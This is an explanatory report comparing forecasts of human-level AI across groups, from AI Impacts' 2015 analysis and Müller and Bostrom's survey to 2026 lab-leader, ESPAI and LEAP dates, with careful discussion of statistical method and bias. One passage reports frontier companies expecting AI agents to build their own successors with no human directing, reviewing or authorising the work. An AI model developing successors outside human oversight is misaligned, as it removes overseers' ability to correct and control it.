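# How predictions of human-level AI differ between AGI researchers, AI researchers, futurists and others

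## Who predicts human-level AI, and how does a prediction become a date that can be compared?

People who work directly on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human intellectual abilities, have tended to predict earlier arrival dates for it than other artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have. This could be because they are biased, or because they know things that others don't yet.

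*Group Differences in AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) divides people who have made public forecasts of human-level AI into four groups and compares their predicted dates. AI Impacts is a research project that studies when human-level AI might arrive and what effects it might have. "Human-level AI" is a loose term for what all the forecasters are predicting, and each survey team defines it differently. "Optimistic", in this literature, means only that a person expects human-level AI sooner, so a forecaster who expects it in 2030 counts as very optimistic even if they think it will be disastrous.

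### Four groups with blurred borders

AGI researchers, such as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, work directly on building general AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, describes them as a small minority in a field that mostly worked on specific problems. The two AGI conferences included in the survey drew 111 people in total. Today most AGI researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

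In this comparison, AI researchers are people who publish in AI or machine learning but do not work on general AI in particular. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early scientists, is an example. Futurists, such as Ray Kurzweil, are known for writing about future technology. "Others" are everyone else, including philosophers, economists, members of the public, and people such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, who both gave forecasts to an interviewer in 2011–2012.

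Some people fit more than one group. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser calls Hans Moravec a "roboticist and futurist". Several people belonged to more than one of Müller and Bostrom's survey groups. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one questionnaire and counted the answer in every group the person belonged to, which makes the groups look a little more alike than they are.

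AI Impacts sorted people even more roughly. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calls the sorting "quick and imprecise". Her colleague Paul Christiano assigned people mostly from his own knowledge of them, with some web searching. He did not think he had looked at the dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. Grace suggests that he may have been more willing to call someone a futurist if that person was confident about futuristic technology, which would make futurists look optimistic partly because of how they were chosen. The predictions made since 2000 include only six from futurists and six from "others", so moving one or two people between groups could noticeably change a group's result. The AGI and AI groups are larger, at 13 and 16, but still small.

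### Medians, percentiles and curves

Medians are safer to compare than means, because one very late date can greatly raise a mean. If five hypothetical forecasters name 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2150 as the year from which human-level AI is more likely than not, their median is 2045, the middle date, and their mean is 2066. If the last forecaster said 3000 instead of 2150, the mean would rise to 2236 and the median would still be 2045. Real answers are skewed in the same way, since nobody predicts an arrival in the past and the future has no end. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any year up to 5000, and the dates given for a 50% chance had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081.

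A median still describes only the middle of a group. A forecaster's percentile of optimism is their rank within their own group, from the soonest prediction to the latest, and it allows a comparison of like with like all the way along. Here a second invented group joins the first:

| Rank within the group | Group A | Group B | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soonest | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| Second | 2035 | 2050 | 15 |
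| Middle (median) | 2045 | 2065 | 20 |
| Fourth | 2070 | 2110 | 40 |
| Latest | 2150 | 2250 | 100 |

The medians are 20 years apart, but that figure is a misleading measure of how far the two boldest or the two most cautious forecasters disagree. AI Impacts found a similarly widening gap between real AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

A cumulative curve shows the same information as a line. Years run along the bottom, and the line's height at each year is the share of the group that thinks human-level AI is more likely than not to have arrived by then. For group A, the line is at zero until 2030, when it steps up to 20%, then rises to 40% in 2035, 60% in 2045, 80% in 2070 and 100% in 2150. The median is the year in which the line crosses 50%. The horizontal distance between two groups' lines is the gap in years at a given percentile of optimism. The vertical distance is the difference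 in the share of people who expect arrival by a given year. In 2050, for example, group A is at 60% and group B is at 40%.

A height of 60% on the curve means that 60% of the people predicted human-level AI by that year, not that the group gives it a 60% chance. Some surveys average probabilities instead, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 90%, 45% and 45%. The average is 60%, yet only one of the three thinks arrival by 2050 is more likely than not. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) averaged probabilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023, fitted a smooth probability curve to the three year-and-probability pairs that each person gave, and took the mean of all the curves. The mean curve reaches 50% in 2047, which may not be the year that the middle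 respondent would name.

### Statements and surveys

People either volunteer predictions of human-level AI, in a book, article, talk or bet, or give them when a researcher selects them and asks. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including both individual statements and surveys.

The four-group comparison uses statements found through a literature search. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature back to the 1950s, and they collected 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, counted 95 that gave a timeline. According to the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts then removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeat predictions that one person made within ten years, and entries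 that did not seem to concern general AI. It also added a few predictions that the search had missed, and ended with 65.

Volunteered predictions probably lean early, partly because people are more likely to publish early dates than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but those who expect it later have no reason to, so someone collecting predictions from all ten books finds only the early dates. People who think human-level AI is near also have more reason to worry about it in public, and publishers have more interest in printing their predictions.

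Surveys weaken these pressures because respondents mostly decide to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and anonymity removes the reward for a striking view. To gauge the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with statements from similar kinds of people. Three survey medians fell within the range of the matching statements. Of the other four, one was 2 years earlier and three were later, by up to 23 years. AI Impacts gives a ballpark figure of about a decade, or a little less, for the typical difference.

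Interviews by Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist writer, fall between the two types. Starting in 2011, he asked 37 experts by what year they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports that 20 of them answered in full, with a median of 2035 for the 50% chance. The interviews resemble a survey, but Kruel chose whom to approach, and AI Impacts counts them as both types.

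### From a loose sentence to a year

Few people who volunteer a forecast state a median. Most say that AI will, or certainly will not, arrive by some date or within some number of years. AI Impacts converts each statement into one or both of two dates. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year from which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not.

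| Statement | minPY | maxIY | What follows about the speaker's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | It is about 2045 |
| "AI will exist by 2060" | 2060 | none | It is 2060 at the latest |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | none | 2080 | It is later than 2080 |

The middle row gives only an upper bound on the speaker's median, the year by which the speaker gives AI a probability of one half of having arrived. Someone who says "AI will exist by 2060" gives arrival by that year a probability above one half. Because this probability never falls as the year gets later, the median must lie before 2060, and it may lie long before. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020. If asked whether there will be AI in 2060, that person would say yes, and the prediction would go into the data as 2060. By the same rule, a remark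 that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 goes in as 3000.

A curve of minPY dates therefore lies to the right of the curve of the speakers' true medians. The size of the shift depends on which years people happened to be talking about, and it may differ between groups. The shift also affects the comparison with surveys, whose respondents usually state their medians outright. The volunteered dates were earlier on the whole than the survey dates even though they can only err late, so the true difference between statements and surveys is probably somewhat larger than the measured one.

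The maxIY makes it possible to record people whom a search for "predictions" tends to miss. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will have passed the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The original collection recorded the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but had no entry for Kapor, though he had committed himself just as firmly. AI Impacts has tried to remove such one-sided entries but thinks some of the bias is unavoidable.

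Armstrong had earlier used a different rule, which reduced every prediction to one "median" date: the stated year if the speaker gave it a 50% chance, the midpoint if the speaker gave a range, and a judgement call for phrases like "within thirty years". AI Impacts objects that this rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. Applied to the cleaned list, Armstrong's rule gives an overall median of 2030, compared with a median minPY of 2037 and a median maxIY of 2033. The choice of rule alone can therefore move the overall median by seven years.

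### Why the mix of people matters

Pooling the two invented groups from the table, with two copies of group A and one of group B, gives fifteen dates with a median of 2050. With one copy of group A and two of group B, the median is 2065, although no individual prediction has changed.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups. Of those who had attended the AGI conferences, 65% replied, against 29% of the hundred most-cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI meetings, so those participants knew who was asking. As a result, AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses, although Müller and Bostrom say that few people in AI pursued general AI directly. The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 among AGI participants, 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050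 in both of the other groups. The median for all respondents together was also 2040, so people who quote that year as "what experts think" are quoting the AGI participants' date.

In a companion review of timelines from 2016, Muehlhauser judged the most-cited authors to be the only group surveyed so far that could represent AI scientists. The other surveys mostly reached people outside AI or enthusiasts for human-level AI, or they chose respondents by no objective standard, such as whoever had attended a particular conference. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half at AGI researchers. Later, larger surveys of published authors have a clearer basis for selection, but they do not settle who should count as an expert. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence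 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare the published authors' forecast of 2047 with those of leaders of frontier labs who expect AGI within one to four years.

The statements come from a narrower range of sources than their number suggests. AI Impacts classed ten of Kruel's interviewees in the dataset as AGI researchers and thirteen as other AI researchers. The dataset holds only 13 and 16 such people from 2000 onward, so Kruel seems to have chosen most of both groups. He asked them all nearly the same question within about two years, which helps comparison, but the results depend on whom he thought of asking and who agreed to answer. Muehlhauser found that Kruel's interviewees, the earliest AI scientists and a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s together accounted for about 70% of the whole collection. MIRI, which paid for the search, had a co-founder in that circle and had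 created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thinks that if the searchers had belonged to machine learning circles instead, they might have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

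## How far apart were the groups when they were first compared?

In May 2015, AI Impacts reported that the median AGI researcher in its collection of public predictions predicted human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median other AI researcher. The comparison covers the 41 predictions in the cleaned MIRI dataset that date from 2000 or later.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
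| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

AI Impacts gives the futurists' median as 2030 on its page about the dataset and as 2031 on its page about group differences.

Cutting the dataset from 95 predictions to 65 could have created some of these differences. AI Impacts removed survey summaries, duplicates and similar entries, along with some predictions that seemed to come from a biased search, where it saw no way to correct the bias. Under Armstrong's rule for reducing each statement to one date, the overall median was 2030 both before and after the cleaning, and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. Individual groups could still have changed without moving the overall median, but AI Impacts kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most of them with a reason, so a sceptic can put them back.

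### From the boldest to the most cautious

At every percentile of optimism, the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the other AI researchers. AI Impacts puts the gap at around 5 years among the soonest predictions in each group, 18 years between the medians, and at least 60 years among the latest predictions. For almost any year this century, the share of AGI researchers who expected human-level AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of AI researchers. Grace adds that 11 of the 13 AGI researchers, about 85%, were more optimistic than the median AI researcher.

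The distribution of the futurists' predictions was close to that of the AGI researchers. At every percentile, the "others" predicted human-level AI at least a decade later than the AI researchers did.

The dataset contains no predictions by AGI researchers from before 2000, so the comparison cannot go back any further. Among the predictions from that period, the median was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. At least part of this 43-year difference arises because the AI researchers mostly made their predictions much earlier than the futurists did. People in every period have tended to predict human-level AI a similar number of years ahead, so those who made earlier predictions tended to give earlier dates. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it looks ahead is only 0.13.

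### How much can 41 predictions support?

The same illusion could occur on a smaller scale among the predictions since 2000, which people made over at least 12 years. Two people who said "in 30 years", one in 2000 and the other in 2012, would agree about how far off human-level AI was, but their predicted dates would be 12 years apart. AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers tended to make their predictions earlier.

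Armstrong later supplied figures that avoid this problem by measuring each prediction from the year the person made it. Grace (2016) published his analysis in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

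AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, and about a third as likely to put it more than 75 years away. So the gap does not come only from some groups making their predictions earlier. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, which suggests that he included the predictions from before 2000. With groups of those sizes, the 8% of AGI researchers in the last column is one person.

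A second difficulty is that a minPY is only an upper bound on the speaker's median, so someone who says "certainly by 2100" may expect human-level AI decades earlier. Remote, safe-sounding years like 2100 fall at the late end of a group's curve, so this problem affects the figure of 60 years more than the figure of 5. If AI researchers outside AGI chose such years more often, some of the gap among the latest predictions comes only from phrasing.

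Kruel's interviews are less affected by both problems, because he asked directly for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI and conducted most of the interviews within about two years. The median answer was 2031 among his AGI researchers and 2062 among his other AI researchers. That gap of 31 years is larger than the 18-year gap in the whole dataset, which is some evidence that neither the timing nor the conversion rule produced the difference. However, the interviews do not independently confirm it, because Kruel chose the interviewees himself and they make up most of both groups in the dataset.

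Luck is a poor explanation for the direction of the gap. If someone split the 29 dates at random into groups of 13 and 16, at least 11 of the 13 would fall before the median of the larger group only about 3% to 6% of the time. (The lower figure uses the eighth date in the group of 16 as its median, and the higher figure uses the ninth.) The size of the gap is much less certain, particularly at the two ends, where the figures of 5 and 60 years each depend on a handful of people.

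This calculation also assumes that people were sorted into groups without bias. Christiano, who sorted them, probably already knew some of their predicted dates. If this led him to place even two borderline people with early dates among the AGI researchers, the case for a real difference would be noticeably weaker.

The medians for futurists and "others" deserve far less trust. In a group of six, the median is halfway between the third and fourth dates, and those two can be far apart. Take six invented predictions:

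2040, 2055, 2062, 2140, 2200, 2300

The median is (2062 + 2140) / 2 = 2101. Now change one person at a time:

| Change | New median | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth person says 2070 instead of 2140 | 2066 | 35 years earlier |
| The last person moves to another group | 2062 | 39 years earlier |
| The first person moves to another group | 2140 | 39 years later |

Any of these changes would move the median by about twice the gap between AGI and AI researchers. AI Impacts also gives two different medians for "others" on the same page, 2101 in one table and 2062 in another that compares statements with surveys. Depending on which is used, the median for "others" is 50 or 11 years later than the one for AI researchers. Six people are too few to show more than that this group's predictions were probably the latest of the four.

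### The finding that experts and non-experts agreed

Armstrong and Sotala had drawn what looks like the opposite conclusion from the same collection. In a 2012 paper, they compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts" and found no visible difference. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 of these predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a strong hint that experts and non-experts used similar mental shortcuts to choose dates, and they saw no sign that the experts' knowledge added anything.

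In *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Armstrong (2012) had noticed that the amateurs were somewhat more likely to name dates over 75 years away, but he too concluded that the groups differed little. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated that there was no visible difference.

The comparison was not really between experts and non-experts. Grace noticed that the public dataset had no column dividing people by expertise, but it did have columns for the method behind each prediction, such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts, and did not apply to the other 33.

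That label seems to have covered intuitions that experts offered without giving reasons, and predictions by non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who argued from a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted AI researchers would have counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups, because the uncleaned list contained several predictions from each and they did not always give reasons. Grace also found the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter among the non-experts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the experts.

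Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. Their division of labour helps to explain the error. Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data* says that Sotala had categorised the predictions, while Armstrong had estimated the median dates. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, says that he had coded the data in one way and that a misunderstanding about its meaning then led to a flawed conclusion in the paper. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* had already called the finding doubtful in June 2015.

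Sotala still defends the paper's broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines. His remaining reasons are that the experts disagree widely, that many past predictions have failed, and that psychologists would expect expertise to develop poorly in a task like this one. These reasons cast doubt on everyone's predicted dates, but the groups' predictions could still differ greatly.

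Even a correct split into experts and non-experts might have shown little difference, because each half would combine a group with earlier predictions and a group with later ones. Using group sizes that fit Armstrong's percentages, 13 of the 35 AGI and AI researchers (37%) put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, as did 8 of the 23 futurists and "others" (35%). These shares are almost identical, even though AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose that range. Only the share predicting human-level AI more than 75 years away still differs, at 17% of experts and 30% of non-experts, but those are only 6 and 7 people. Experts as a whole could therefore resemble non-experts even if there were a large gap between two kinds of expert.

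### A survey with smaller gaps

These figures all come from one small collection, most of it from people who had volunteered their views or whom Kruel had picked. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom put the same question to four defined groups and found much smaller gaps. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming science continued without major disruption. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table shows each group's median answers.

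| Group | Responses | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The groups had different outlooks. Most participants in the philosophy conference did no technical work, and they were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI participants were mostly technical people who wanted the field to return to general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The most-cited authors were senior, older than the average academic, and often based in the United States.

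The AGI participants gave a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI that was 8 years earlier than the philosophy group's and 10 years earlier than those of the other two groups. For a 10% chance, however, the Greek researchers gave an earlier date than the AGI participants. The AGI participants' dates were earlier than those of the most-cited authors by 2 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance, and 5 years for a 90% chance.

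The gap here is 10 years, smaller than AI Impacts' 18, mostly because the AGI participants' date is later. Their 2040 is 7 years after the 2033 of the AGI researchers in the MIRI dataset, while the most-cited authors' 2050 is almost the same as the AI researchers' 2051. Volunteered predictions tend to be earlier than survey answers, which may explain some of this difference. The conference participants were also a broader group than the 13 people Christiano had classed as AGI researchers.

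Each of the three probability columns describes a typical member of a group, so the 90% column shows when that member becomes nearly sure of HLMI, not what the group's most cautious members think. These medians therefore cannot confirm or refute the 60-year gap among the latest predictions. The means offer some evidence, because a few very late answers can dominate them. For a 50% chance, the mean was 2073 among AGI participants and 2072 among the most-cited authors, so some AGI participants must also have given very late dates. The philosophy group and the Greek researchers had later means, 2092 and 2097.

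Respondents could also answer "never", which Müller and Bostrom left out of the averages. Seven people chose it for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the middle answer for a 90% chance 14 places later in the list of answers sorted by year, so 2075 is too early as a summary of what all 170 people thought. The effect on the gaps between groups is unknown because the published results give only the total number of "never" answers, not the number from each group.

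One version of the results shows no gap between the AGI participants and the most-cited authors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* takes its figures from Bostrom's 2014 book and lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070, as does the survey's results page on the website of PT-AI, the philosophy conference. The first set matches the row for all respondents, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The same table gives the philosophy group's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who replied, and the rate was 49%. The paper's dates are almost certainly correct.

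People who declined to answer might have held different views. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors to press them for answers, but only three replied with one. The two most-cited authors expected HLMI sooner than their group's median, and the third respondent, from the philosophy conference, expected it later. Three answers are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but they don't support the idea that the most-cited authors who didn't respond would have made their group's estimates later.

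The AGI participants stood out more on other questions. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. When asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI participants chose whole brain emulation (simulating a scanned human brain), while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI participants also gave an average probability of 24% to an outcome as bad as an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

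Müller and Bostrom's survey led other researchers to suspect that AI experts in general would be more cautious. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts and suggests that people in AGI may be predisposed to expect HLMI early. Computer scientist Oren Etzioni had tested a similar idea in March 2016 by sending a survey to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but his results are hard to compare with Müller and Bostrom's.

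Two older polls that Müller and Bostrom describe show a wider contrast. In 2006, organisers of a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI asked the audience, which included many prominent AI researchers, for the earliest date when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said in more than 50 years and another 50 said never, which puts the median later than 2056. In 2009, 21 participants in an AGI conference gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and of one doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The questions differ too much to attribute the whole contrast to the groups, though Nobel-level research is also a difficult target.

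## How far apart are the groups in 2026?

Early in 2026, the heads of several companies that build general AI gave dates for human-level AI between 2026 and 2030. In the latest large survey of published AI researchers, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2042, and the median member of a panel of experts from several fields named 2050. The company leaders expect human-level AI 12 to 24 years sooner than these researchers and experts, depending on which forecasts are compared. In 2015, AI Impacts put the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers at 18 years.

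### Today's groups

Most AGI researchers now work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leaders of these labs often predict publicly when human-level AI will arrive, but the views of other employees are harder to find.

Published AI researchers are still a distinct group. AI Impacts has surveyed them four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), each time contacting people with recent papers at leading AI venues.

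No group today corresponds exactly to the futurists, but the closest is people who forecast more systematically. Superforecasters were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

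In the 2015 comparison, economists, policy experts and the public fell under "others". The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, now regularly surveys people like these through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also includes superforecasters. LEAP's experts are AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers.

The groups still overlap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as from universities and policy institutes. One of them, the economist Anton Korinek, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations, so he could count as an economist or as a member of a frontier lab.

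### The latest dates

The table runs from the soonest dates to the latest. Each group was dating something slightly different, which could explain part of the gaps.

| Group | Latest date | What the date refers to | When they answered | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | 2026 to 2030 | AGI or human-level work, in each speaker's own sense | Early 2026 | 4 people |
| AI Futures Project | 2029 to 2032 | AGI | February 2026 | A small team |
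| AI researchers in a Cybernews poll | About 2029 to 2031 | AI that matches a well-trained human on a wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | 103 |
| Metaculus users | October 2032 | The "first general AI system" | July 2026 | About 1,900 |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2042 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 1,580 |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | 2047 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | At least 264, together with the experts |
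| Experts (LEAP) | 2050 | The same | April–May 2026 | At least 264, together with the superforecasters |
| US public (LEAP) | No AGI date; 2037 for a narrower milestone | AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | Not given |

The LEAP dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a summary of the panel's eighth wave. They apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought 80% likely.

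### Lab leaders and everyone else

The widest gap is between lab leaders and nearly everyone who answers surveys. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects statements from several of these leaders. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that AGI was likely within a few years, possibly by 2027. Elon Musk expected it by the end of 2026 if his company xAI could expand its infrastructure. In February, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that AI would match people at most professional work within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious, giving AGI about a 50% chance by 2030.

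TechBullion is not a strong source, since the same article gives the result of the 2023 survey of AI researchers as 2040 instead of 2047. However, the leaders' statements fit the one-to-four-year range that Sarma and colleagues give for frontier lab leaders.

Hassabis's date of 2030 is the easiest to compare with a survey because he gave it a 50% probability. It is 12 years earlier than the published researchers' 2042. That is less than the 18-year gap of 2015, but both sides now expect a much shorter wait, so the disagreement has grown in relative terms. The AGI researchers' median of 2033 was 21 years after 2012, and the other AI researchers' 2051 was 39 years after, slightly less than twice as far. Hassabis's date is 4 years after 2026 and the published researchers' is 16 years after, four times as far. The published researchers' date is sixteen times as far from 2026 as Amodei's 2027.

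Four well-known executives are a poor sample of the people who build general AI, and their dates may lean early because they volunteered them. Some people with similar experience expect AGI to take longer. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, puts it about a decade away because he thinks current designs for AI agents are not close to general capability.

Some evidence suggests that short timelines are not limited to remarks by chief executives. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these companies are delegating their own research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It reports that the companies expect agents to develop their own successors between 2027 and 2028, with no human directing, reviewing or authorising the work. Anyone who expects full automation of AI research by 2028 probably also expects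 human-level AI fairly soon, though not necessarily by the same date, since a system could automate AI research and still be unable to do many other jobs.

Evidence about less senior staff comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Some worked at frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others at universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The university researchers were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews do not provide a median date for either group, but they suggest that views differ by employer even among prominent researchers in the same field.

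### Published researchers from 2016 to 2024

ESPAI is the best record of how AI researchers' views have changed, because AI Impacts has asked about the same milestone in every round.

| When they answered | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

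The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026) reports the latest date, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, but Grace and colleagues give 2060.

The predicted date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in just over a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another 5 years earlier before the end of 2024.

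Changes in who took part could explain some of this movement, though the wider sample in 2023 probably does not explain the large drop. The 2022 survey covered authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey covered six venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks this sample probably under-represents frontier-lab researchers.

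A single year also doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to early dates. In October 2023, they gave HLMI an average chance of 10% by 2027, the year that Amodei later mentioned. So as a group, they thought a date like his was unlikely but possible. That average could come from many people who each gave a small probability or from a few who were nearly certain.

The predicted date also depends on the question asked. In the 2024 round, the date by which machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. This difference within one survey is larger than any gap between the groups in the main table.

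### Superforecasters have caught up with experts

In 2022, superforecasters expected AGI much later than experts did. Both groups made forecasts and debated them in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, while experts gave a 45.5% chance.

In LEAP's eighth wave, the median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they can't be compared directly with the XPT percentages. Halving the 80% chance of arrival before 2100 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 for superforecasters and by 2050 for experts. The superforecasters' figure is about twice what it was in the XPT, while the experts' is slightly lower. But the two projects used different definitions and different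 experts, so the lower figure may not mean that experts have become more cautious.

The new order is much less certain than the narrowing of the gap. Three years is a small difference next to the typical expert's own uncertainty, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. (These two dates describe the spread of one typical expert's probabilities. They are not the dates given by the most optimistic and most cautious quarters of the panel.)

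On other questions about AI, superforecasters do not always expect faster progress than experts. LEAP asked about measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of software tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Their forecasts for the longest tasks AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were almost the same, at 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3.4 hours for experts.

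In the LEAP survey, experts expected AI to have a slightly larger effect on society by 2040 than superforecasters did. Panellists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who took part in both the first and eighth waves, experts averaged 8.06 and superforecasters averaged 7.89.

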